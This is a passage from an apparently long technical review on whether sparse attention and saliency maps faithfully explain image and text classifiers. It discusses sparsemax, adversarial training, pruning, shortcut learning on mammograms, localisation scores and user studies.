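| Recurrent, SST | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

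The entropy is high in most rows. In a 200-word review, an entropy of 0.72 corresponds to an effective number of about 45 words per vector, so attention that selects a single vector could still depend on dozens of words. This is the paper's strongest evidence against interpreting sparse attention as a short list of words.

Meister and colleagues also suggest that sparsity may encourage the network to mix more information into each vector. These figures don't support that, because the entropy is slightly lower with sparsemax in five of the six rows. The differences are mostly small compared with the variation between texts.

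They next asked whether sparser attention narrows the set of words that influence the final output, and found that the set stayed broad at every sparsity setting. They also report correlations between *λ* and the entropy of word importance, with magnitudes from 0.41 to 0.94. The values in the preprint's table are negative, which would mean that influence became more concentrated as *λ* rose, but they write in the text that it became more spread out. Because of this contradiction, the correlations can't be used as evidence for either conclusion.

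On IMDb, the correlation between attention and word importance fell as *λ* rose. Meister and colleagues conclude that sparse attention may be a less faithful explanation. Part of the fall could come from their measure, a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties, because sparse attention ties all the words with zero weight. Suppose ten words in a 200-word review have different positive weights, the rest have zero, and no two words are equally important. The highest possible correlation is then about 0.31, even if those ten words are the most important ones and are ranked in the right order.

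The results in the table are also mixed, since the correlation rises in two rows. When importance is measured by removing one word at a time instead, the correlation rises in three of the six cases and falls in the other three.

Attention matched the importance of the internal vectors much better. For the recurrent network, the gradient-based correlation was 0.77 to 0.80 with softmax and 0.97 or 0.98 with sparsemax. Much of this follows from the design, because a vector with zero weight can't affect the weighted sum. Sparse attention in these networks is therefore a fairly good guide to which internal vectors the classifier used, but not to which words it used.

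According to Meister and colleagues, Treviso and Martins had a more favourable result in 2020, finding that sparse attention made their own measure more useful for explaining decisions. Both findings can be right, because a few selected words could help explain a decision without matching a gradient-based ranking of every word. Meister and colleagues also accept that gradients are not a ground truth for importance.

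### Right answers with the wrong focus

Sparse attention has a better chance of showing what a model relies on if the patches don't exchange information first. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) studies networks of this kind. Each input is a mosaic of one foreground part, which determines the class, and eight background parts. A focus network scores each part separately, softmax turns the scores into weights, and a classification network receives the weighted average. Training uses only the class labels, but the researchers know which part is the foreground, so they can check how often it gets the highest weight.

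In their small artificial examples, networks reached 100% accuracy but focused on the right part only about 67% to 70% of the time. Pandey and colleagues describe three ways this can happen:

- The focus network mistakes one of three classes for background. The classification network then learns that an average made up of background means that class.
- The focus network is too simple to separate foreground from background, but the classification network makes up for its errors.
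- The classification network can identify the class even from an equal average of all nine parts, so the focus network never has to learn much.

The first case is like a network that identifies puffins and razorbills from the bird itself, but outputs "gull" whenever its attention is on rock. The map would highlight the rock, and a viewer would look there for evidence of a gull.

In preliminary experiments, when an accurate network focused on the wrong parts of its input, its attention was usually spread out, so forcing attention to be sparse seemed a promising remedy. Pandey and colleagues tested this on mosaics of nine small photographs, with a car, plane or bird as the foreground. They compared softmax, softmax with an entropy penalty, sparsemax, and spherical softmax, which squares each raw score and divides it by the sum of the squares. They also tried hard attention, which passes on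 only one photograph. Each method averaged either the photographs or features computed separately from each one.

| Attention | Entropy, photographs | Correct focus, photographs | Entropy, features | Correct focus, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.03 | 79.8% | 1.13 | 86.2% |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 0.81 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 83.6% |
| Sparsemax | 0.49 | 91.4% | 0.71 | 85.5% |
| Spherical softmax | 1.06 | 91.1% | 1.27 | 91.3% |
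| Hard attention | 0.07 | 87.6% | 0.12 | 86.5% |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that methods designed for sparsity help interpretability. Their results with photographs give this some support, because sparsemax raised correct focus by almost 12 percentage points. But spherical softmax gave nearly the same gain without making attention any sparser by entropy, and the entropy penalty made attention sparser without any real gain in correct focus. With features, the least sparse method gave the best focus. How the functions affect training probably matters more than sparsity itself. Hard attention also lowered accuracy to 92% with photographs and 74% with features, compared with about 95% for the other methods.

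On a separate artificial dataset with three classes, the paper reports that hard attention focused on the correct part in only 12% of cases but classified 97% of cases correctly. Both figures can't be right if the classifier receives only the part with the highest weight, as the paper describes. The background parts are independent of the class, so relying on them could add at most 33 percentage points, which limits accuracy to about 45%. The result is not good evidence that hard attention fails.

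With sparsemax, if a photograph in the mosaic has zero weight, replacing it with any other photograph whose raw score is also below the threshold leaves the output unchanged. Softmax can't guarantee this. On average, about two of the nine photographs had a weight above 0.01, so the classifier received very little of the mosaic. The guarantee depends on the focus network scoring each part separately, whereas in a vision transformer, replacing a patch also changes the other tokens.

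### Evidence maps that determine the class score

An evidence map limits the rescaling trick because the class score is computed directly from the map. Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025), in *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, use this design to grade two eye diseases from photographs of the retina. A convolutional network extracts features, an attention module combines them, and a final layer produces one evidence map *A* per class. The class score is the average of the map's entries, and softmax turns the class scores into probabilities.

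The training loss is

*L* = cross-entropy + *λ* Σ |*A*|

where the sum covers every location and class, and *λ* now sets the strength of the penalty. The cross-entropy is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Shrinking all the evidence reduces the penalty, but it also brings the class scores closer together, which makes confident predictions impossible. The network therefore can't shrink its evidence maps for free, as it could with attention weights.

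Even so, this penalty doesn't directly favour evidence concentrated in a few locations over weak evidence spread across many. With four locations, evidence of (4, 0, 0, 0) and of (1, 1, 1, 1) both give a class score of 1 and a penalty of 4*λ*. Evidence of (6, −2, 0, 0) gives the same class score but a penalty of 8*λ*. The penalty discourages evidence that cancels out, along with any evidence too weak to justify the penalty it adds. This fits an example from Djoumessi and colleagues, in which the maps for the wrong classes mixed positive and negative evidence without the penalty, but had almost no positive evidence with it.

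An image can affect a class's probability even when the map for that class is empty. Softmax depends only on differences between class scores, so evidence against "healthy" can raise the probability of "diseased" just as evidence for "diseased" can.

A larger problem is that each location can depend on much of the photograph. Djoumessi and colleagues tried two convolutional networks on images 512 pixels wide. In ResNet50, one location can draw on an area of 427 by 427 pixels, or about 70% of the photograph. In BagNet-33, it can draw on only 33 by 33 pixels, or about 0.4%. The attention module then brings in information from other locations, so even in the BagNet version a location can depend on pixels outside its own square. A single bright location in the ResNet version shows where the network added evidence to the class score, but that evidence could have come from almost anywhere in the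 eye.

The penalty changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. For diabetic retinopathy, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 85.3% with BagNet and from 85.4% to 84.7% with ResNet. For age-related macular degeneration, it stayed at 78.6% with ResNet and rose from 76.8% to 77.3% with BagNet. But Djoumessi and colleagues observed that stronger sparsity often made the network miss late stages of disease, especially of diabetic retinopathy. In the diabetic retinopathy collection, 73% of the photographs show no disease and only 1% show the most advanced stage, so a network could fail on the most serious cases and lose almost no overall accuracy.

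They also tested faithfulness by removing the highest-ranked patches and recording how far the network's confidence fell. The sparse BagNet did best for diabetic retinopathy, but the sparse ResNet did better for macular degeneration, perhaps because that disease damages larger areas. These results are better evidence that a network relies on the patches its map highlights than the sparsity of the map is. But the tests compare different networks, so some of the difference could reflect how each one reacts to missing patches.

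### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the task instead of penalising the map. During training, an adversary alters every pixel by up to a small amount *ε*, in whatever way does most harm, and the network has to classify the altered image. Chalasani and colleagues show why this leads to sparsity in a linear model with two classes, which multiplies each pixel *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results. The adversary's best move is to shift each pixel by *ε* against the sign of its weight. This reduces the score for the correct class by

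*ε* Σ |*w*ᵢ|

so every unit of weight costs *ε*. Suppose *ε* is 0.1. If a pixel's average association with the correct label is 0.5, giving it weight is worthwhile. If the association is only 0.05, the weight costs more than it contributes, and training tends to push it towards zero. Chalasani and colleagues prove a version of this for the average training step, under assumptions about the data and the loss.

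In a linear model, small weights also mean small attributions, because integrated gradients gives each pixel a score proportional to its weight multiplied by its difference from a reference image. Training that shrinks the weights therefore shrinks the scores too, and a sparse map of such a model does show that it relies on few pixels.

For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Chalasani and colleagues compared the gain in the Gini index over ordinary training with the gain from an L1 penalty on the network's weights. The ranges cover two attribution methods.

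| Data | Model | Gain from adversarial training | Gain from L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Deep | 0.06 | 0.004 to 0.007 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Deep | 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Deep | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Mushroom (table of features) | Linear | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spambase (table of features) | Linear | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Penalising the weights makes attributions almost as sparse as adversarial training does in the linear models, but it has very little effect in the deep networks, which shows that sparse parameters do not reliably lead to sparse attributions. Adversarial training reduced accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but by 4.7 points on Fashion-MNIST.

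Of the methods in this section, adversarial training gives one of the better reasons to expect a network to rely on fewer features, because it penalises dependence on many weak features rather than the appearance of the map. But a higher Gini index doesn't confirm this for a deep network, and adversarial training doesn't raise the index on every dataset. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered the Gini index by 0.03 to 0.05 on American signs and raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 on German signs.

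They suggest that the sparsifying effect fails on low-resolution images. That can't be the whole explanation, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are only 28 and 32 pixels wide. The weak adversary in these tests, with an *ε* of 0.01, may also contribute. Yet with an *ε* of 0.1 and a different network, the index for the American signs was still 0.01 to 0.03 lower than with ordinary training, although some of the maps looked sparser.

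### Pruning

Pruning removes parameters from a network, usually the ones closest to zero. The pruned network doesn't necessarily use fewer pixels, because even a convolutional filter with a single nonzero weight slides over the whole image.

According to the abstract of *Smaller is Better*, pruning "enforces sparsity in learned representation" and makes maps easier to understand. Suwal, Garg and colleagues removed 10% to 20% of the parameters, either before or after training, and used the Gini index to measure the sparsity of three kinds of gradient-based map. No pruned network scored more than 0.01 above the unpruned one. On American signs, pruning before training lowered the index by 0.04 to 0.25. The researchers acknowledge that pruning doesn't simply make attributions sparser, but they find the maps of pruned networks clearer, because these follow the outline of a pedestrian more closely.

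Both observations could be correct, because the Gini index does not depend on position. But the researchers judged the maps to be clearer by inspecting examples themselves.

One of their theoretical arguments also doesn't establish sparsity. They expect pruning to shrink the gradient, but halving every gradient leaves the Gini index and the mean importance score unchanged.

The faithfulness test removed the highest-ranked pixels, filled the gaps from neighbouring pixels with some added noise, and measured the fall in accuracy. With plain gradients on American signs, accuracy fell faster for every pruned network except one that had lost whole filters before training. If the faster fall reflects better maps, faithfulness improved with no increase in sparsity. But missing pixels could also disrupt pruned networks more easily, and a comparison with random removal would help to check this.

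A second pruning study, *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025), did find sparser maps. The researchers took a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of ImageNet photographs and repeatedly removed the smallest parameters, reset the rest to their starting values and retrained the model, until 70% of the parameters were gone. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86% throughout.

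The Gini index peaked with about 10% of the parameters removed for plain gradients and about 20% for integrated gradients, then levelled off. In the removal test, plain gradients were most faithful at 20% pruning. Integrated gradients hardly improved up to 20%, where its maps were sparsest, and was most faithful at 50% to 70%, where some example maps had become noisier.

The researchers also looked at what the network had learned about parachutes, using a method that groups similar image crops into "concepts". With light pruning, the main concepts still showed brightly coloured canopies. From 30% pruning onwards, they increasingly mixed canopies with water, fabric and other textures. This is an informal result for one class, but it shows a possible drawback of pruning that the Gini index would miss. A map could have one bright spot on the canopy even if the features behind it had become harder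 to describe.

### One network, sparse and dense maps

Some methods change only the map. Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, build a map directly from the insertion and deletion tests:

1. Starting from a blurred photograph, the method repeatedly restores the patch that raises the class score most, until the score reaches 90% of its original value.
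2. It orders the remaining patches by starting from a black image and repeatedly adding the patch that gives the lowest class score. The patches it adds first rank as least important.
3. It gives each patch a value based on how much the class score changes at that patch's place in the order, with adjustments that preserve the order.

The result is usually a sparse map. For a dense version, the method gives every patch above a small cut-off a value based on its rank, so that the fifth and fiftieth patches differ much less in brightness. A setting *γ* blends the two maps, from 0 (sparse) to 1 (dense), and can be changed without running the network again.

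Walker and colleagues compared three settings on 100 ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Insertion (higher is better), *γ* = 0 / 0.5 / 1 | Deletion (lower is better), *γ* = 0 / 0.5 / 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, 16-pixel patches | 0.864 / 0.849 / 0.812 | 0.259 / 0.262 / 0.350 |
| ViT-Tiny, 16-pixel patches | 0.882 / 0.882 / 0.861 | 0.140 / 0.140 / 0.159 |
| ViT-Base, 32-pixel patches | 0.916 / 0.916 / 0.914 | 0.206 / 0.206 / 0.214 |

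For two of the three networks, the sparse map and the half-dense map have identical scores. Each comparison uses the same network and photographs, so the difference in brightness is not evidence of a difference in reliance. Even the fully dense map scores only slightly worse for the network with 32-pixel patches. The larger changes for ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches are harder to explain, since the blending should preserve the order of the patches, but enlarging the map to individual pixels before the test may alter it.

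The sparse setting scores best on Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which takes the values into account. Walker and colleagues say that this measure encourages sparse attributions, so the result isn't independent evidence that sparse maps are better. The method's high insertion scores aren't independent evidence either, because the method chooses its patches to maximise them. The method also did well on tests it wasn't built for, including one that removes patches and records classification accuracy instead of the class score.

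The method's first step shows what the model relies on more directly than the brightness of the finished map does. Across 100 photographs, ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches needed an average of 48 of 196 patches (about 24% of the image) to reach 90% of its original class score. With 32-pixel patches, it needed 6.5 of 49 (about 13%). The search adds one patch at a time, so it could miss a smaller set that would also reach that score, and it blurs the rest of the photograph instead of removing it. But the count comes from running the network and doesn't depend on how sparse or dense a user makes the map.

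## Focus in the wrong place, and what users gain from it

Suppose a search like this one confirms that a classifier needs only a few patches, and its map marks those patches correctly. The classifier may still be using the wrong part of the picture, and a person who sees the map may still not understand the decision. A low mean importance score is not evidence on either point.

### A bright line on mammograms

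A shortcut is a feature that often occurs with the correct label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. Bobowicz, Rygusik and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Based Deep Learning System for Classification of Breast Lesions*, found one in a network that sorts mammograms into cancer and non-cancer. The network cuts each mammogram into overlapping patches and computes a feature vector for each patch separately. An attention pooling layer then weights and combines these vectors for the classifier. Because each vector contains information only from its own patch, a high weight is better evidence that the network used the patch than it would be in a vision transformer.

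The first networks did surprisingly well after little training. The researchers looked at the attention maps and found the highest weights along the edge of the image, near the chest wall. Some mammograms had a thin bright line there because part of the X-ray machine was misaligned, and most of those mammograms showed cancers. The networks had learned to treat the line as a sign of cancer. The medical experts on the project had not noticed the line before.

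The researchers cut a 20-pixel-wide strip from every image and trained the network again. Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 76.4%, and attention moved to areas they considered medically relevant. A second measure, the chance that a random cancer image gets a higher score than a random non-cancer one, fell only from 0.866 to 0.846, which is within the variation between training runs. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the maps, the fast training and the lower accuracy are all evidence of the same shortcut.

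Accuracy alone would have favoured the flawed network. A sparsity score would not have revealed the flaw either, because it ignores where the highly weighted patches are. Bobowicz and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not compute a sparsity score. Their training method also makes attention more focused by teaching the network to tell the eight patches with the highest weights from the eight with the lowest. This step could sharpen attention on a bright line as easily as on a tumour.

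### Attention and a pathologist's outlines

Researchers can check whether attention is in the right place by asking an expert to mark the image. Song, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Feature Extractors, Aggregation Strategies, and Classification Hierarchies*, did this for networks that identify types of ovarian cancer from microscope slides. They computed features for each patch with three pretrained networks, Phikon-v2, CTransPath and UNI, and trained the same attention method on each network's features. A pathologist with over 20 years of experience outlined regions on 256 slides.

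The researchers compared the maps with the outlines by eye for only three slides. Attention based on Phikon-v2 looked scattered on all three, while attention based on the two stronger networks formed clear regions. On a slide of clear cell carcinoma, the pathologist had outlined normal tissue, and both stronger networks led to low attention there and high attention on the surrounding tumour, as one would hope. On a slide of endometrioid carcinoma, however, the highest attention lay outside the outlined area. Song and colleagues describe this pattern as organised and as a reflection of what the model had learned, but by that standard almost any tidy pattern would count in the model's favour.

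They also calculated a ratio for the annotated slides:

alignment ratio = mean attention inside the outline / mean attention over all the tissue

A ratio of 1 means that the outlined region gets as much attention as the rest. The average distance from 1 was 0.080 for Phikon-v2, 0.094 for UNI and 0.113 for CTransPath. UNI and CTransPath, the stronger networks, both differed significantly from Phikon-v2.

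These distances show that attention is related to the outlines, but not that it is in the right place. Some outlines marked tumour and others marked normal tissue, so Song and colleagues ignored the direction of the difference. If an outline marks a tumour, a ratio of 1.1 means the tumour gets more attention than average and a ratio of 0.9 means it gets less, but both count as a distance of 0.1. Recording what each outline marked would have let them separate the two cases. The distances are also small, and even shuffled attention would rarely give a ratio of exactly 1, so a shuffled control would help show how much of each distance is due to chance.

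The comparison gives some support to the idea that scattered attention can be a bad sign. In separating the most common cancer type from the others, the networks built on Phikon-v2 had an average area under the curve of 0.679, compared with 0.953 for CTransPath and 0.978 for UNI. Guessing would give 0.5. The attention layer has little to guide it when the features carry little information about the cancer type.

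### When the evidence covers the whole picture

Scattered attention can also be correct. A forest seen from above has no single distinguishing part like a puffin's beak. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) studied classifiers for overhead images, where one type of land often fills most of the frame and looks much the same throughout.

One example from Klotz and colleagues is an image that is almost entirely forest. A masking method highlighted all of the forest about equally, giving a map with a Gini index of 0.08. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels, highlighted one small area, giving a map with a Gini index of 0.47. Anyone who takes a high Gini index as a sign of a good explanation would choose the LRP map, which the researchers call compact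 but misleading. The masking map is less concentrated than their control maps of random numbers, whose Gini index averaged 0.19 on the same collection.

The example shows that the Gini index can't be used to tell which map is right, but it doesn't fully establish that the LRP map is wrong. Klotz and colleagues compare the maps with a labelled picture of where the forest is, and the classifier might have needed only part of the forest. The masking method also tends to produce spread-out maps. In their main experiments, the images were 120 pixels wide and the masking squares were 50 pixels wide, moved 10 pixels at a time. Even if the output depended on a single pixel in the middle, the squares that covered it would together span about 56% of the image. A better test of the LRP map would be to hide the small area it marked, and then hide everything except that area.

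Another of their images gives more direct evidence that a classifier can work without any one region. The network's task was to detect agricultural land, which covered much of the picture. Blacking out the 10% of pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest left the network's certainty at 0.98, and blacking out half of the pixels still left it at 0.64. A sparse map of this image would falsely suggest that the decision depended on one part of a field.

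The size of the region also affects the mean importance score directly. Suppose one class covers 80% of an image and another covers 10%, and the network recognises each from evidence spread evenly over its area. Faithful maps of the two classes have means of 0.80 and 0.10, so their Sparsity ratios are 1.25 and 10. The second ratio is higher because the class covers less of the image, not because the map is better.

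Klotz and colleagues also compared five attribution methods on these images. DeepLIFT, which is similar to LRP but measures changes from a reference image, produced the most concentrated maps. The middle column of the table shows the share of the highest-scoring pixels that lie on the labelled class. The faithfulness estimate is the correlation between the scores of the highest-ranked pixels and the drop in the model's certainty when those pixels are removed.

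| Method | Gini index | On the labelled class | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| LRP | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| LIME | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Masking | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Random numbers | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Of the five methods, the most concentrated had the lowest share of top pixels on the right class. The least concentrated had the highest faithfulness estimate. That estimate favors masking, because both the method and the test replace pixels with a fixed value. Even so, the results in the table are no reason to prefer the sparser maps.

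### Localisation scores

The middle column of that table is a localisation score, a measure of how well a map agrees with a person's marking of where the object is. *LaFAM* (2024), which proposes an attribution method that needs no labels, uses several of them:

- The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.
- Top-*K* intersection is the share of the *K* highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object.
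- Relevance rank accuracy takes as many top pixels as the object contains and gives the share of them that lie on it.
- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's positive score that lies on the object.

A focused map can do well on some of these scores and poorly on another. Suppose the puffin fills 50 of 196 patches, and a map gives equal scores to five patches on the beak and 0 to all the others. The map passes the pointing game and has a relevance mass accuracy of 1. Its relevance rank accuracy is only about 0.31, because the software has to fill the other 45 places in the top 50 arbitrarily from the patches tied at 0. If the classifier uses only the beak, the low score is a fault of the measure.

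A localisation score should also be compared with the score of a random map. If the object fills 80% of the picture, a map of random numbers has about 80% of its top pixels on the object, and if the object fills the whole picture, every map scores 1. On one of the collections that Klotz and colleagues used, the best method had a top-*K* intersection of 0.50, and random numbers had 0.47. The researchers also tested ten measures of map quality by checking whether each stayed stable under slight noise and changed when stronger noise altered the prediction. On this test, where 1 is ideal, the two localisation scores had the lowest results, 0.51 and 0.52, and the Gini index was only slightly better at 0.57.

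Even with a good baseline, a map's agreement with a person's marking measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness to what the model uses. For example, if a network recognised ships partly from the surrounding water, a faithful map would score lower for highlighting water when the person had marked only the ship.

A low score is therefore a useful warning. If Bobowicz and colleagues had had outlines of the tumours, the maps that highlighted the edge would have scored badly, and high accuracy with poor localisation would have been a good reason to look for a shortcut. A high score is less informative, because a shortcut can lie on the object itself. If every puffin in the training photographs wore a researcher's leg ring, a classifier that relied on the ring would have excellent localisation scores.

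### Comparison with human gaze

Records of where people look can replace hand-drawn outlines. Ayyar and colleagues used gaze records for 284 of the Mexican building photographs, from an experiment in which people tried to identify each building's architectural style. The classifier had much the same task, so these records are more relevant than gaze from people who were just looking around.

Filtering the attention maps made them slightly more like the gaze records. The average correlation with gaze rose from 0.410 for attention rollout to 0.450 with the filter, and to 0.489 when the method also used gradients for the chosen class. All three correlations varied by about 0.17 between photographs. This is weak evidence that removing faint attention makes a map look more natural to people.

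More sparsity would not keep improving the match, though. Similarity, another of the measures, scales the map and the gaze record so that each sums to 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values at every position. Suppose people's gaze is spread evenly over 20 of 196 patches. A map that puts all its score on two of those 20 patches has a similarity of 0.10, and so does a uniform map. A map scores higher on this measure if it is about as spread out as human gaze.

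Ayyar and colleagues use gaze as a proxy for how interpretable a map is to people, and argue that an explanation can be useful without being strictly faithful. That may be true of a map that directs a viewer to an interesting part of a building, but the same standard is risky for checking a classifier. Radiologists looking for a tumour would have little reason to look at the edge of a mammogram, so the maps that exposed the shortcut would have scored poorly when compared with their gaze.

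### What people learn from a map

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran an online study with separate groups of participants to test whether maps made by LRP help people understand a classifier. The maps helped participants learn about some of the image features the network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

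These results are compatible. After seeing several maps, a birdwatcher may learn that the network responds to beaks but still not know how it will label a puffin whose beak is hidden or a razorbill in unusual light. Alqaraawi and colleagues argue that researchers should look beyond explanations of single images. If they are right, making each map sparser may not address the main problem, because the viewer must still work out the general rule from individual decisions.

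*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) comes closer to testing sparsity itself. It compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra step that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The table gives the Gini index of plain gradient maps, with the network's accuracy in brackets.

| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
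|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 (89.9%) | 0.74 (79.9%) | 0.73 (80.3%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 (90.9%) | 0.68 (80.5%) | 0.67 (80.8%) |
| ImageNette | 0.51 (96.3%) | 0.53 (70.8%) | 0.54 (66.6%) |

In one study, 65 participants rated the maps from the network with blurring as more sufficient and more trustworthy. Sparsity can hardly explain a preference for these maps over those from adversarial training alone, because the two differ by at most 0.01 on the Gini index. Adversarial training had made the maps change more when the network's output barely changed, and blurring reversed at least part of that instability. Participants may also have liked the smoother appearance.

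The ratings measure what people thought of the maps, which may differ from what they learned from them. On all three collections, the network with blurring was 9.6 to 29.7 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary one. It resisted deliberately altered images better, which was some reason to trust it more, but viewers could not have learned either fact from the maps. A map that raises trust regardless of how well the network works could do harm.

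### The case for fewer regions

Sparse maps are easier to check. A person has fewer bright regions to inspect, and can test each one by painting over it and running the classifier again, which is manageable for five regions but tedious for a hundred. A sparse map is also easier to contest because it marks specific regions as important. In the mammograms, for example, the attention maps highlighted the edge of the image, where an expert could see that there was no tumour. If attention had been spread across the whole breast, the researchers might have missed the line.

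But a map can also be sparse because it leaves out evidence the model uses. If a classifier uses both the puffin's beak and the sea behind it, a map that shows only the beak prevents viewers from questioning the use of the sea, which is the evidence that most needs questioning.

Several papers take it for granted that sparse maps help users. Suwal and colleagues write that higher sparsity makes explanations more comprehensible and "human-friendly", and note that quantitative measures of this kind need no human validation. *LaFAM* describes the Gini index as a check on whether the highlighted features are predictive, although the calculation doesn't use the model's predictions. Klotz and colleagues say the preference for sparse maps comes from ordinary photographs, where a few distinctive features often define a class.

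Gomez and colleagues left the benefit of sparsity to be tested with users. They say such experiments are uncommon because they are expensive and most machine-learning researchers aren't used to running them. What each experiment tests depends on the task. Some researchers hide the highest-scoring areas and ask people to recognise the object, which tests whether the map marks what people need. Asking people to predict the network's output is closer to testing whether they understand the network.

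None of the user studies described here changed only the sparsity of a map and measured understanding, but such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could use one network and one attribution map per photograph, and sharpen or flatten the scores without changing their order, as Gomez and colleagues did for their illustration. Separate groups would see the sharp maps, the flat maps or no maps. All participants would then do the task from *One Explanation is Not Enough*, which is to predict the classifier's output for a new set of patches from the same image.

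The photographs should include some that the network gets wrong, some where it uses a shortcut, and some, like the forest, where the evidence is spread out. If sparsity itself helps, the group with sharp maps should predict the network's output more accurately, or as accurately in less time. If that group is only more confident, the sharper maps have made people feel they understand the network without improving their understanding.
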